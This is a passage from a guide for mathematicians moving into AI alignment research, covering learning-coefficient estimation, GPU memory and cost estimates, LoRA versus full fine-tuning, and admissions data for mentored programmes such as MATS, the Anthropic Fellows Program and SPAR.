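| 0.0001 | 0.53 | Levels off |
| 0.001 | 1.09 | Levels off |
| 0.002 | None | Grows without limit |

Problems with the smallest and largest step sizes are visible on a plot of the loss. A step size of 0.001 is more dangerous, because the plot looks normal while the estimate is more than twice the true value. To catch this, Lau and colleagues use the acceptance rate from an older sampling method, which measures how much numerical error each step adds. They recommend keeping the rate between 0.9 and 0.95. In this example it would be about 0.8, so the check would detect the problem.

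The appendix's instructions for the check have two problems. They say to increase the step size if the acceptance rate is too low, but larger steps cause the errors in the first place, so the step size should be reduced instead. The formula for the rate also defines ε differently from the sampling step, so someone who copies both into a program has to halve ε in one of them. A mathematician who derives the formula before using it would catch both problems, but a coding agent that copies the appendix faithfully might not.

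A negative estimate is another warning sign. It means the sampler found points with a lower loss than w*, so w* may not be a minimum. Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step, a shorter run or a stronger pull, but each risks making the estimate insensitive to the shape of the loss.

### Checking estimates against known answers

Proofs that SGLD samples correctly usually assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly, and neural networks break this assumption. The loss w⁴ shows why the assumption matters. A step without noise increases |w| whenever εnβw² > 1, which happens beyond |w| ≈ 3 when n = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001. Since the noise is unbounded, the sampler will eventually reach this region and diverge. But typical values of w are around 0.1, so this will practically never happen in a run of realistic length, and the method can still work.

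Without a proof, researchers need test cases with known answers. Exact values of λ are rare because the only known general method for computing them is to resolve the singularities of the loss, a notoriously hard problem in algebraic geometry. Deep linear networks are an exception, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi found a formula for λ that covers any depth and width. These networks multiply the input by several matrices in sequence, so they compute only linear functions, but their parameters have a complicated geometry. The smallest example is y = abx. If the target function is zero, its loss is proportional to a²b², which is the earlier example with λ = 1/2.

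Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the two agreed closely. They had to choose new settings for each range of network sizes, lowering the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest and raising the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000. Some runs still diverged. For an image-recognition network, where the true λ was unknown, they trusted only comparisons made with identical settings. In those comparisons, higher learning rates and smaller batches led to a lower λ and better test accuracy.

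In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the comparison into a benchmark and ran five samplers on it. The best was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses the same kind of adaptive sampler to extend the method from prediction to learning from rewards. Researchers still tune samplers by hand. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists settings for five experiments, and the largest step size is 300 times the smallest.

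Passing a test on linear networks doesn't prove that an estimate is right for a transformer, whose loss has a different shape. It mainly rules out gross errors in the code and the sampler. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures local volume directly, which takes only a few samples, whereas SGLD may need many passes through the data.

### From small networks to language models

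Researchers can now run these estimates on language models with billions of parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) lists applications to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. Resolution says this research connects pure theory to practical applications.

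Much of the recent work uses a related quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how a part of the network responds to a small shift in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. About half matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. The clusters remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

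The most promising result for alignment comes from *Patterning*, where researchers changed the training data to influence which algorithm a network learns. In a small language model, they sped up or delayed the formation of the circuit that copies repeated text. In a network that checks whether brackets balance, they controlled which of two algorithms it learned by targeting the algorithms' local learning coefficients. If this worked in large models, developers could steer a model away from an unwanted way of solving a task, even when that way and a good one give the same answers in training. However, checking brackets is much simpler than the tasks large models perform, and this result is far from showing that the method would work there.

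A number computed for a large model may not describe that model. Ji and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, the sampler moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. The average loss then describes a region that the trained model isn't really in. Pulling the sampler back hard enough to preserve the predictions makes the estimate reflect only the pull.

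They therefore tested the geometry against a circuit they had identified independently, using interventions alone. The circuit matches brackets in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. They measured the curvature of the loss around each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and small networks) at 154 points in training, for a total of 22,176 measurements. If the geometry reflects the computation, a component's curvature should change when its importance for matching brackets changes.

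It did, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Curvature is therefore a better indicator of when the model is changing than of which part is responsible. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to individual components, but it missed the continued growth of a component that had already joined the circuit. The model also got only 59.5% of the closing brackets right, so the circuit was for a skill it had only partly learned.

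The programs for the geometric approach run at scale, and their results correlate with something real. But no one can yet check the approach's estimates for large language models against known values.

### The mathematics and the engineering behind it

In the work on groups, the most useful mathematical skill was recognising a familiar structure in a table of numbers. The explanation based on representations began at a party, where Sam Marks and Joe Benton saw the connection between representation theory and permutations. Marks supplied the core idea, and Chughtai then wrote the code and ran all the experiments. In the later work, Jacob Drori predicted that the vectors would form a ρ-set. A theorist can therefore contribute a great deal if someone else on the team is the main programmer.

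Recognition alone also misled people. The representation account did not capture how the neurons carried out the computation, though it is arguably the most elegant of the three and the one a representation theorist would find the most natural generalisation of the circle. Researchers corrected it by looking at histograms of individual neurons, which takes patience more than theory, and then stating an explanation precisely enough for a proof to fail. Wilson Wu led the engineering, ran most of the experiments and proved most of the theoretical results. Having one person do all three probably helped, since each failed proof showed which networks to look at next.

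The engineering was modest by the standards of AI research. Someone who has finished the earlier study sequence could train the hundred or so tiny networks with different seeds, save their activations, and replace chosen parts. Training many networks mattered as much as the theorems, because a researcher who trained only one S₅ network could easily have ended up with one that the ρ-set account explains perfectly.

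The learning coefficient required deeper mathematics and harder engineering. Algebraic geometry provides the definition, the proof that λ is a rational number and the exact values for linear networks. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research on the learning coefficient at Timaeus. But whether an estimate can be trusted depends on the step size, the pull and the length of the run. Judging these takes numerical analysis and statistics, which most pure mathematicians would have to learn. They would also need to learn how to run tens of thousands of sampling steps on a large model, or work with colleagues who can.

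People with less training can now do some of the mathematical work. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) was produced with AI tools, which its author used to formulate and check proofs and to write and review code. The author then took responsibility for the result. Being able to check a derivation, or to invent a case with a known answer, is therefore more valuable than being able to produce the derivation.

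Levine recommends representation theory as an entry point for studying what networks learn, and geometry for studying how they generalise. These two cases support the advice, but they are favourable examples. Researchers chose group multiplication because they already had a complete theory of the right answers, and mathematicians who found that their theory explained nothing about a network have mostly not published that result.

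## Running experiments on GPUs

Before starting a job on a GPU, a researcher should estimate whether it will fit in memory, how long it will take and what it will cost. Each estimate takes a few multiplications. The examples here use a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096 (the number of coordinates in the vector it keeps for each token).

### What a GPU does

A modern GPU is a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, connected to fast memory (jianyuh, 2026, *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*). The NVIDIA H100, a common research card, has 80 GB of this memory. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives its peak speed as about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. But the card can move only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second between memory and cores, so the cores must do about 300 operations per byte to avoid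 sitting idle.

Generating a single answer uses only a small fraction of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. For each new token, the GPU reads all 14 GB of the model's weights, which takes 4.2 milliseconds, and does about 1.4 × 10^10 operations, which take 0.014 milliseconds. It can therefore produce at most about 240 tokens a second. If it generates 64 answers at once, it reads the weights once per step for all of them, and each step takes hardly any longer.

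The earlier experiment on truthful answers needed about 1,520 prompts per model. At 300 tokens an answer, generating the answers would take at least 32 minutes one at a time and, in principle, about half a minute in batches of 64. Standard libraries for serving models do this batching. Using one of them is better than having a coding agent write a replacement, since OpenAI's agents did worst on serving code.

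### Fitting the job in memory

Each layer of a standard transformer has about 12h² parameters, where h is the width: 4h² in the attention step and 8h² in the small network that follows it. With h = 4,096, 32 layers have 6.4 billion parameters. The tables that convert between tokens and vectors account for most of the rest. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights take 14 GB. To run the model without training it, *Transformer Math 101* (Anthony, Biderman and Schoelkopf, 2023), a guide from the research group EleutherAI, suggests allowing 20% extra, or about 17 GB.

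Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes much more memory than running it. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts each parameter's step size using running averages of its gradient and its squared gradient. Each average takes four bytes per parameter, and the program also keeps a four-byte copy of every parameter. With two bytes for the working weight and two for its gradient, the total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB, which is more than an 80 GB card can hold. Some libraries also keep a four-byte copy of the gradients, which raises the total to 140 GB, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*.

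The four-byte copy of the weights prevents a rounding problem. In bfloat16, the usual two-byte format, the next number after 1 is 1 + 1/128. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 a thousand times should give 2, but the weight stays at 1 because each sum rounds back to it.

The program also has to keep activations until it has used them to compute the gradient. Hugging Face estimates their size in bytes as

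L · s · b · h · (34 + 5as/h),

for L layers, b sequences of s tokens, and a attention heads per layer. With 32 heads and one sequence, this gives 3.5 GB for 500 tokens but 29 GB for 2,000, because the attention weights grow with the square of s. FlashAttention, a standard method that computes attention in small pieces, avoids storing those weights and brings the second figure down to about 9 GB.

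Saving activations to disk for a probe can take even more space. For 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens, one vector per layer at every token takes 10,000 × 500 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 TB. Saving one layer at the last token takes only 82 MB. Computing all the vectors takes about three minutes on an H100 and costs roughly 20 cents, whereas storing them costs about $65 a month at the 5 cents per gigabyte listed in Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*. A researcher who isn't sure which layers matter should save a few and run the model again if necessary.

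### Estimating time and cost

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the activations and the weights.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, at 6 operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 7 × 10^9 × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^18 operations. No card runs at its advertised speed throughout a job. Lockwood, in *LLM training*, assumes 40% of the peak for an H100, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the job takes 10,500 seconds, or 2.9 hours, on one card.

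EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Runpod lists the H100 SXM at $4.39. At these rates, the job would cost between $8 and $13. These prices change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026, and that cards available without a contract had sold out.

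A card that costs less per hour can make the job more expensive. EleutherAI's rule of thumb for the older A100 is 1.2 × 10^14 operations a second, so the same job would take 9.7 hours. At Runpod's A100 price of $2.19 an hour, that comes to $21, compared with $13 on Runpod's H100.

Most first experiments are much smaller than this. Fine-tuning for three passes on the 500 honest answers from the earlier example, at 200 tokens each, takes about 30 seconds of arithmetic, which may be less time than it takes to load the model.

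The budget should cover more than the runs in the final write-up. Comparing two conditions with five seeds each takes ten runs, and mistakes add more. Hugging Face ran over 4,100 benchmark experiments for its playbook, or over 16,000 runs counting tests. Many of the tests were presumably short, but a newcomer should expect to pay for several runs for each one they report.

### Choosing a model

An API lets researchers send prompts to a company's model and pay by the token. It is the easiest choice if the experiment only compares answers, such as those given with and without an instruction not to repeat myths. But an API usually doesn't show activations, and the company can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. Probes and ablations require an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

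The first run should use a small model. A model with half a billion parameters needs about 8 GB for full training, plus memory for activations, and takes a fourteenth of the larger model's time. Most bugs in the data, the loss and the saving of results will show up there too. The software company Scott Logic (2023) found that memory measured on small models extrapolates well to larger ones, so the small run also helps check the memory estimate. The scientific result may not carry over, though. A very small model might know too few facts to answer the questions correctly, which would make an experiment on lying meaningless.

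### LoRA or full training

LoRA, which ARENA students also learn, trains only adapters, low-rank additions to the weight matrices. Rank-32 adapters on every matrix in the example model's layers contain 18 × 32 × 4,096 parameters per layer, or about 75 million in all. Only the adapters need gradients and Adam's averages.

| What the card holds | Full training | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 14 GB | 14 GB |
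| Adapter weights | None | 0.15 GB |
| Gradients | 14 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Adam's averages and the four-byte copy | 84 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Total before activations | 112 GB | 15.2 GB |

This just about fits on a 24 GB card when processing one 500-token sequence at a time, and Runpod rents such a card for less than a dollar an hour. LoRA also avoids computing nearly all the gradients for the original weights, so it needs about 4PD operations instead of 6PD. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results of Thinking Machines Lab's post of the same name, likewise puts LoRA's compute at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning.

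According to Thinking Machines Lab's guide, LoRA can match full training if the settings are right. The lab recommends putting adapters on all the weight matrices, because adapters on attention alone do worse even with the same number of trained parameters. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full training does, and people often forget to raise it when they adapt old code. A mathematician who makes this mistake could easily conclude that an intervention has no effect when in fact the model has barely trained.

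Two models with the same score can differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions have very different structures. An interpretability result for a LoRA-trained model might therefore not hold for a fully fine-tuned one.

Comparing LoRA and full training fairly is also difficult. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained models on insecure code or bad medical advice to study emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour to other topics. It used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, which was half the 2 × 10⁻⁵ used for full training rather than ten times higher. Its LoRA variant multiplies the adapters by 64/√32 ≈ 11 instead of the usual 64/32 = 2, which makes up for some of the difference. Researchers would have to try several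 learning rates for each method to separate the effect of the method from that of the rate.

LoRA is the sensible default for a newcomer. Full fine-tuning is worth the extra trouble when the claim is about fully fine-tuned models, or when the data set is too large for a small adapter to learn.

### One card or several

The easiest way to use five GPUs is to run the same experiment on each with a different random seed. The runs don't need to communicate, and if one crashes, the other four continue. Splitting a single run across GPUs only makes sense if it doesn't fit or would take too long on one.

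In data parallelism, every card holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The cards average their gradients before each update, which keeps the copies identical. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the result should match training on one card, up to rounding. But this fails if the parts contain different numbers of answer tokens. If one card has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 with an average of 1, the average over all the tokens is 1.1, but the average of the two cards' losses is 1.5, which gives short answers too much weight. Data parallelism saves time, but it doesn't reduce the 112 GB that each card has to hold.

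Model parallelism splits one copy of the model between cards. One form, tensor parallelism, divides the matrices, using the fact that X[W₁ W₂] = [XW₁ XW₂]. The cards have to exchange results within every layer, so they need very fast connections. Hugging Face measured a significant loss of speed when going from 8 cards to 16. Another form, pipeline parallelism, puts layers 1 to 16 on one card and layers 17 to 32 on the next. One card is always idle if the batch goes through in one piece, but with the batch split into eight pieces, the forward pass takes nine steps and each card is idle for only one.

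PyTorch also offers fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), in which each card processes its own part of the batch but stores only a share of the weights, gradients and Adam's averages. The cards collect each layer's weights just before using them. Two H100s would each hold 56 GB of the 112 GB, which leaves some room for activations. FSDP is probably the first thing to try for full training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The 2.9-hour job would take about an hour and a half, at roughly the same total cost.

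### Records and restarts

A configuration file lists every setting that could change the result. The program should read its settings from this file and save a copy with the output. A short one might look like this:

```yaml
model: example-7b              # with its exact version
data: honest_pairs_v3.jsonl
code_version: 8f3c2a1          # from Git
seed: 4
lora_rank: 32
learning_rate: 1e-4
sequences_per_step: 16
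save_every_steps: 200
gpu: H100 80GB
```

The log should record the loss, gradient size, tokens processed per second and memory in use. It should also include a few of the model's answers at regular intervals, because the loss can fall while the answers get worse. Files on a rented machine may disappear when the rental ends, so the program should copy its logs and results elsewhere as it runs.

A checkpoint is a saved state from which training can continue. It has to include the weights, Adam's averages, the step number, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. A checkpoint takes about 84 GB for full training of the example model but under 1 GB for LoRA, since the original weights haven't changed.

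How often to save depends on how often runs fail. Suppose saving takes δ minutes and a run fails every M minutes on average. Saving every T minutes uses a fraction δ/T of the time, and each failure loses about T/2 minutes of work, so the total fraction of time lost is about δ/T + T/(2M). This is smallest at T = √(2δM). If saving takes two minutes and the run fails once a day, the best interval is about 76 minutes.

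Resuming from a checkpoint needs a separate test. The researcher trains a tiny model for 200 steps without stopping, then repeats the run but stops at step 100 and restarts from the checkpoint. The two loss curves should agree. If the second one jumps at step 101, the program probably didn't restore Adam's averages. If the program restarted the data from the beginning, the curve may look fine even though the model is training on the same examples again, so the test should also compare the examples used at each step.

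### How common faults appear

When a GPU runs out of memory, PyTorch stops with an out-of-memory error, and the timing is a good clue to the cause. If the error occurs while the model is loading, the weights don't fit. During the first pass, activations are the likely cause, and at the first update it is probably Adam, which doesn't create its running averages until then. An error after three hours is often caused by an unusually long example, which running the longest examples first would have revealed within a minute. Another possibility is that the program computes test losses without switching off gradients and stores them in a list, which keeps each loss's activations in memory.

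The usual remedy is to process a smaller part of the batch at a time and add up the gradients before each update. The program can also discard most activations and recompute them during the backward pass. This adds at most one extra forward pass, which raises the compute from 6PD to at most 8PD. EleutherAI also describes versions of Adam that store each average in one byte per parameter, which would cut the memory in the example from 112 GB to 70 GB.

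An idle GPU doesn't cause an error, but it does increase the bill. The best check is to compare the training speed in the log with the estimate. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, full training of the example model should process about 9,500 tokens a second. If the log shows 900, the GPU may be waiting for the CPU to prepare text, or the batches may be too small. The utilisation figure from NVIDIA's monitoring tool is less helpful, because it can read 100% while the cores are waiting for memory. PyTorch's profiler draws a timeline of CPU and GPU activity that makes the gaps easy to see.

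Numerical overflow usually appears as a loss of `nan` ("not a number"). The older two-byte format, float16, can't hold anything above 65,504. A softmax of the scores 12 and 12 should give 1/2 and 1/2, but e^12 is about 163,000, so a naive program computes infinity divided by infinity. Subtracting the largest score from all the scores first prevents this without changing the answer. Bfloat16 covers about the same range as four-byte numbers, so it rarely overflows, but it is less precise. Underflow, in which tiny gradients round to zero, is harder to notice because some parameters stop updating while the loss still looks reasonable.

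The same configuration file can give two different results, partly because floating-point addition isn't associative. With 32-bit floats, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A GPU adds numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the card, the software version and the batch size. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a different order can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

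To check whether there is also a bug, the researcher should run the job twice on the same card and compare the losses. If they agree to several digits at first and slowly drift apart, rounding is the likely cause. If they differ clearly at the first step, the program is probably using an unrecorded random choice or different data. A conclusion that changes with rounding isn't solid enough to publish, which is another reason to run several seeds.

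### Which projects need many GPUs

Many current alignment experiments need only one GPU. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned models to induce emergent misalignment and then tried to reverse it. Every training run used LoRA on a single H100 or similar GPU. Each run to induce misalignment took 20 to 75 minutes, which would cost about $1.50 to $5.50 at Runpod's H100 price, though a study with many combinations of models and data sets costs much more in total. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) used a model with 14 billion parameters to test whether the order of training matters. The model's weights take 28 GB, and one version of the experiment trained a single rank-1 adapter. On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter would have 8,192 parameters.

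*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* shows how much the hardware needed depends on the training method. For the same family of 32-billion-parameter models, full training used eight H100s with FSDP, while LoRA used a single GB10, a chip that NVIDIA sells in desktop computers. The estimate of 16 bytes per parameter explains why full training used eight cards. By that estimate it needs 512 GB before activations, and eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves 16 GB per card for activations.

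Projects also need many cards if the model is too large to run on one. A model with 405 billion parameters needs 810 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter, more than a machine with eight H100s can hold, so even reading its activations requires a cluster or a compressed version of the weights. Training a language model from scratch is even more expensive. EleutherAI advises against using fewer than 200 billion tokens, and training the 7-billion-parameter model on that many takes about 5,800 H100-hours. That would take eight months on one card or about four days on 64, and cost roughly $28,000 at Runpod's cluster price. Some questions about how a behaviour develops during training require training from scratch, unless somebody has published checkpoints from a similar model. A newcomer should look for those first, even with a fellowship's compute budget.

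## Getting into a mentored research programme and working in it

A mentored research programme gives a newcomer a budget for GPUs and a few months with an experienced researcher. In principle, MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) all accept people with no machine-learning experience, but getting in is hard. MATS takes 4% to 7% of its applicants and suggests bootcamps such as ARENA as preparation.

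### What the programmes offer

The autumn 2026 MATS cohort worked for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, and covered housing, meals and travel. At Runpod's H100 price, $8,000 buys about 1,800 hours, enough to run 2.5 H100s continuously for a month. The next cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, but applications closed on 6 September. For that cohort, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the computing budget to up to $16,000 a month for technical projects.

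Most fellows stay longer. They can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied. Early in the year, MATS (2026) put the share of all fellows who continue at about 75%. Someone deciding whether to take leave may therefore want to plan for the chance that they might be away for a year.

Anthropic's programme lasts four months. According to its job description for the 2026 cohorts, fellows receive $3,850 a week (about $16,700 a month), plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. They mostly use open-weight models and public APIs, so they could do similar work elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who need permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS can arrange visas for participants in Berkeley.

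SPAR is part-time and remote, which suits a lecturer who can't leave their job. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, according to SPAR. Mentors are often fairly junior, because the programme looks for mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow.

| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows | SPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks, often extended | 4 months | 3 months |
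| Hours a week | 40 | 40 | 5 to 20 |
| Pay | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | No stipend advertised |
| Computing | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | Depends on the project |
| Expected output | A research plan and a poster, often a paper later | A public result, such as a paper | A presentation, usually a paper or preprint |

### How they choose people

MATS divides its places into streams, each led by one mentor or team with its own research area. For the winter 2027 cohort, applicants first submitted two written answers of 200 to 600 words and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Those who advanced in the empirical track then took one or two work tests, which are timed tasks that resemble the job. One tested research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and the other was a coding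 task of three to five hours. Applicants who got through then applied to particular streams, where mentors could add their own interviews and work tests before ranking the people they wanted.

The choice of stream matters a lot for admission. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, selects people for his MATS stream separately. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025), he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 people then join a paid five-week online phase, which ends with a two-week project in pairs, and about eight go on to the full programme. The summer 2026 deadline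 for his stream was 23 December 2025 (DMANET, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, 2025), nearly four weeks before the general deadline.

Anthropic checks references, gives technical assessments and interviews, and finishes with a discussion about research. Applicants need to be fluent in Python, but they don't need a project of their own, because mentors pitch ideas to the fellows after they arrive.

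SPAR applicants apply to individual projects, and each mentor decides independently. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application were an independent draw, these figures would correspond to success rates of about 9%, 5% and 5% per application. Extra applications therefore seem to help, though people who send only one or two probably choose projects that fit them better. Popularity also varies between projects, with one receiving 249 applications and another five.

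### What the MATS formula rewarded

The best public evidence on what helps an applicant comes from a set of unsigned pages by MATS (2026), dated 10 May, about how it chose its summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. A language model rated the applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the ratings for the empirical track as follows:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills,

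technical skill = 0.50 × ML engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

One extra tier in ML engineering added 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.175 to the score, compared with 0.105 for software engineering and 0.07 for mathematics. The total could range from 0 to 4.

The research term was a bigger obstacle for mathematicians. MATS counted research in full if it was directly relevant to the chosen streams, at 85% if adjacent and at 60% if distant. A topologist with the top research rating of 4 would have received 0.50 × 4 = 2 points for directly relevant work, but only 1.2 for distant work. Raising her ML engineering rating from 0 to 4 would have added only 0.7 points, not enough to make up the 0.8 difference.

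If she had done enough alignment research for her experience to count as adjacent, she would have had 1.7 points, a gain of 0.5, which equals nearly three tiers of ML engineering. One small project might not have changed the classification, but it seems a better use of a spring than another programming course.

The score mostly served to screen applicants out. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score. Nearly everyone in the top fifth reached the final stage, where mentors ranked 29% of them. Mentors ranked 3% or fewer of the applicants in each of the bottom three fifths. MATS has since changed its tests and may have changed the formula, so these exact weights are an unreliable guide for tailoring an application.

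### What mentors chose

Mentors' preferences differed from the formula's weights. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* examines which ratings predicted whether at least one stream ranked a finalist. It covers the 480 finalists who had all five ratings, 65 of whom were ranked. In a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each rating with the others held fixed, research had the largest coefficient (1.275), followed by mathematics (0.522), software engineering (0.330) and soft skills (0.105). The coefficient for ML engineering was −0.195, so MATS gave it no weight in the fitted formula.

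MATS compared the two formulas by their AUC (area under the curve), which von Klinski and colleagues also used to score their lie detectors. Here the AUC is the chance that a random applicant whom mentors ranked scores higher than a random one they didn't, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose mentors rank two applicants with mathematics ratings of 3 and 4, and don't rank three others with ratings of 1, 2 and 3. The ranked applicant has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs and ties in the other, so the AUC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

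The original formula had an AUC of 0.674 among these finalists, and the fitted one had 0.710. The improvement is small, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily. The fitted formula also had an advantage because it was tested on the same people used to fit it.

The pattern differed greatly between research areas. Each coefficient in the table, adapted from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating.

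| | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability tests | Control and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Applicants ranked | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Research | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| ML engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Mathematics | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

A coefficient of 1.16 means one more standard deviation in mathematics multiplies the odds by e^1.16 ≈ 3.2. An applicant with a 5% chance of being ranked by an interpretability stream would have about a 14% chance if their mathematics rating were one standard deviation higher and their other ratings were the same. The table leaves out Nanda's stream because he runs his own selection.

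Mentors may want mathematical skill itself, since interpretability uses a lot of linear algebra. The rating could also reflect general ability that the other ratings miss. The regression can't separate these explanations, but the difference matters little to an applicant.

### A test on which high mathematics ratings went with low scores

A combined stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI gave some finalists a five-hour research-engineering test, which 87 people completed. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the mathematics rating had an AUC of 0.337 for predicting an above-median result (95% interval 0.233 to 0.456). This means that in about two-thirds of pairs with one person above the median and one below, the person below had the higher mathematics rating, counting ties as half.

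The rank correlation, which uses the full range of test scores instead of splitting them at the median, was weaker and not clearly different from zero (−0.169, interval −0.371 to 0.045). In roughly normal data, a correlation of that size would correspond to an AUC of about 0.42. The median split probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. MATS also compared the test with several ratings and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

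Selective admission could by itself produce a negative relationship between mathematical and engineering skill among the people admitted. Suppose applicants receive whole-number ratings from 0 to 4 in each subject, and every combination of ratings is equally common. A programme admits those whose two ratings add up to at least 6. Among those admitted, the average engineering rating is 4 for people with a 2 in mathematics, 3.5 for those with a 3, and 3 for those with a 4. The correlation between the two ratings is −0.5, though it was zero among all applicants. If the people admitted were then tested only on engineering, mathematical skill would appear harmful even if it had no effect.

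MATS's actual selection step combined more ratings, so the effect would be weaker, but the 87 had also passed a second selection step before they received the test. Mathematicians may also really be worse at research engineering because they have practised it less. We can't tell from these data how much each explanation contributes.

The gate explains less of the result from the regression on 480 finalists, which compares people with the same other ratings. A gate that depends only on those ratings doesn't bias such a comparison if the model is otherwise right. But MATS also let people through by other routes. For example, a language model recommended 133 finalists for particular streams. If such people had low ML-engineering ratings but strengths that no rating captured, ML engineering would look less useful than it is. The ML-engineering and software ratings may also overlap too much for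 a regression to separate their effects.

### How far to trust the analysis

The pages are unsigned. One cites a CLAUDE.md file, which gives instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI probably did much of the work. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are safer to rely on. For instance, the text describes the mathematics coefficient for control and oversight streams as strongly negative, but the table lists it as +0.15.

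"Math" in these results is also a language model's rating of an application, not a mathematics degree. A physicist who described long derivations could have received a higher rating than an algebraist who mentioned only a thesis title.

Missing data are a more serious problem. The empirical track had 791 finalists, and mentors ranked 147 of them. The regression leaves out the 311 finalists who lacked a rating. Mentors ranked 82 of those (26%), compared with 14% of the 480 it includes, so more than half of the people mentors wanted are missing from the regression. If the same share is missing in interpretability, the coefficient of 1.16 depends on about 18 ranked applicants.

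The result is still some reason for a mathematician to apply to several interpretability streams, but it doesn't justify neglecting engineering.

### What coding tests predict

MATS began using general programming tests from the company CodeSignal in winter 2023–24, to save mentors the work of screening applicants. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that test scores in three later cohorts predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.709, 0.703 and 0.783, but didn't predict mentors' ratings of the fellows. The rank correlations between scores and ratings were −0.106, −0.184 and 0.022, in groups of 57 to 71 people.

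MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. But these correlations include only people who got in, most of whom could already program. If programming skill matters only up to a certain level and nearly everyone admitted is above it, scores won't predict performance among fellows, even though the test keeps out people who would struggle. Rocket and colleagues found that 40% of the fellows they accepted had perfect scores, which left little variation in scores.

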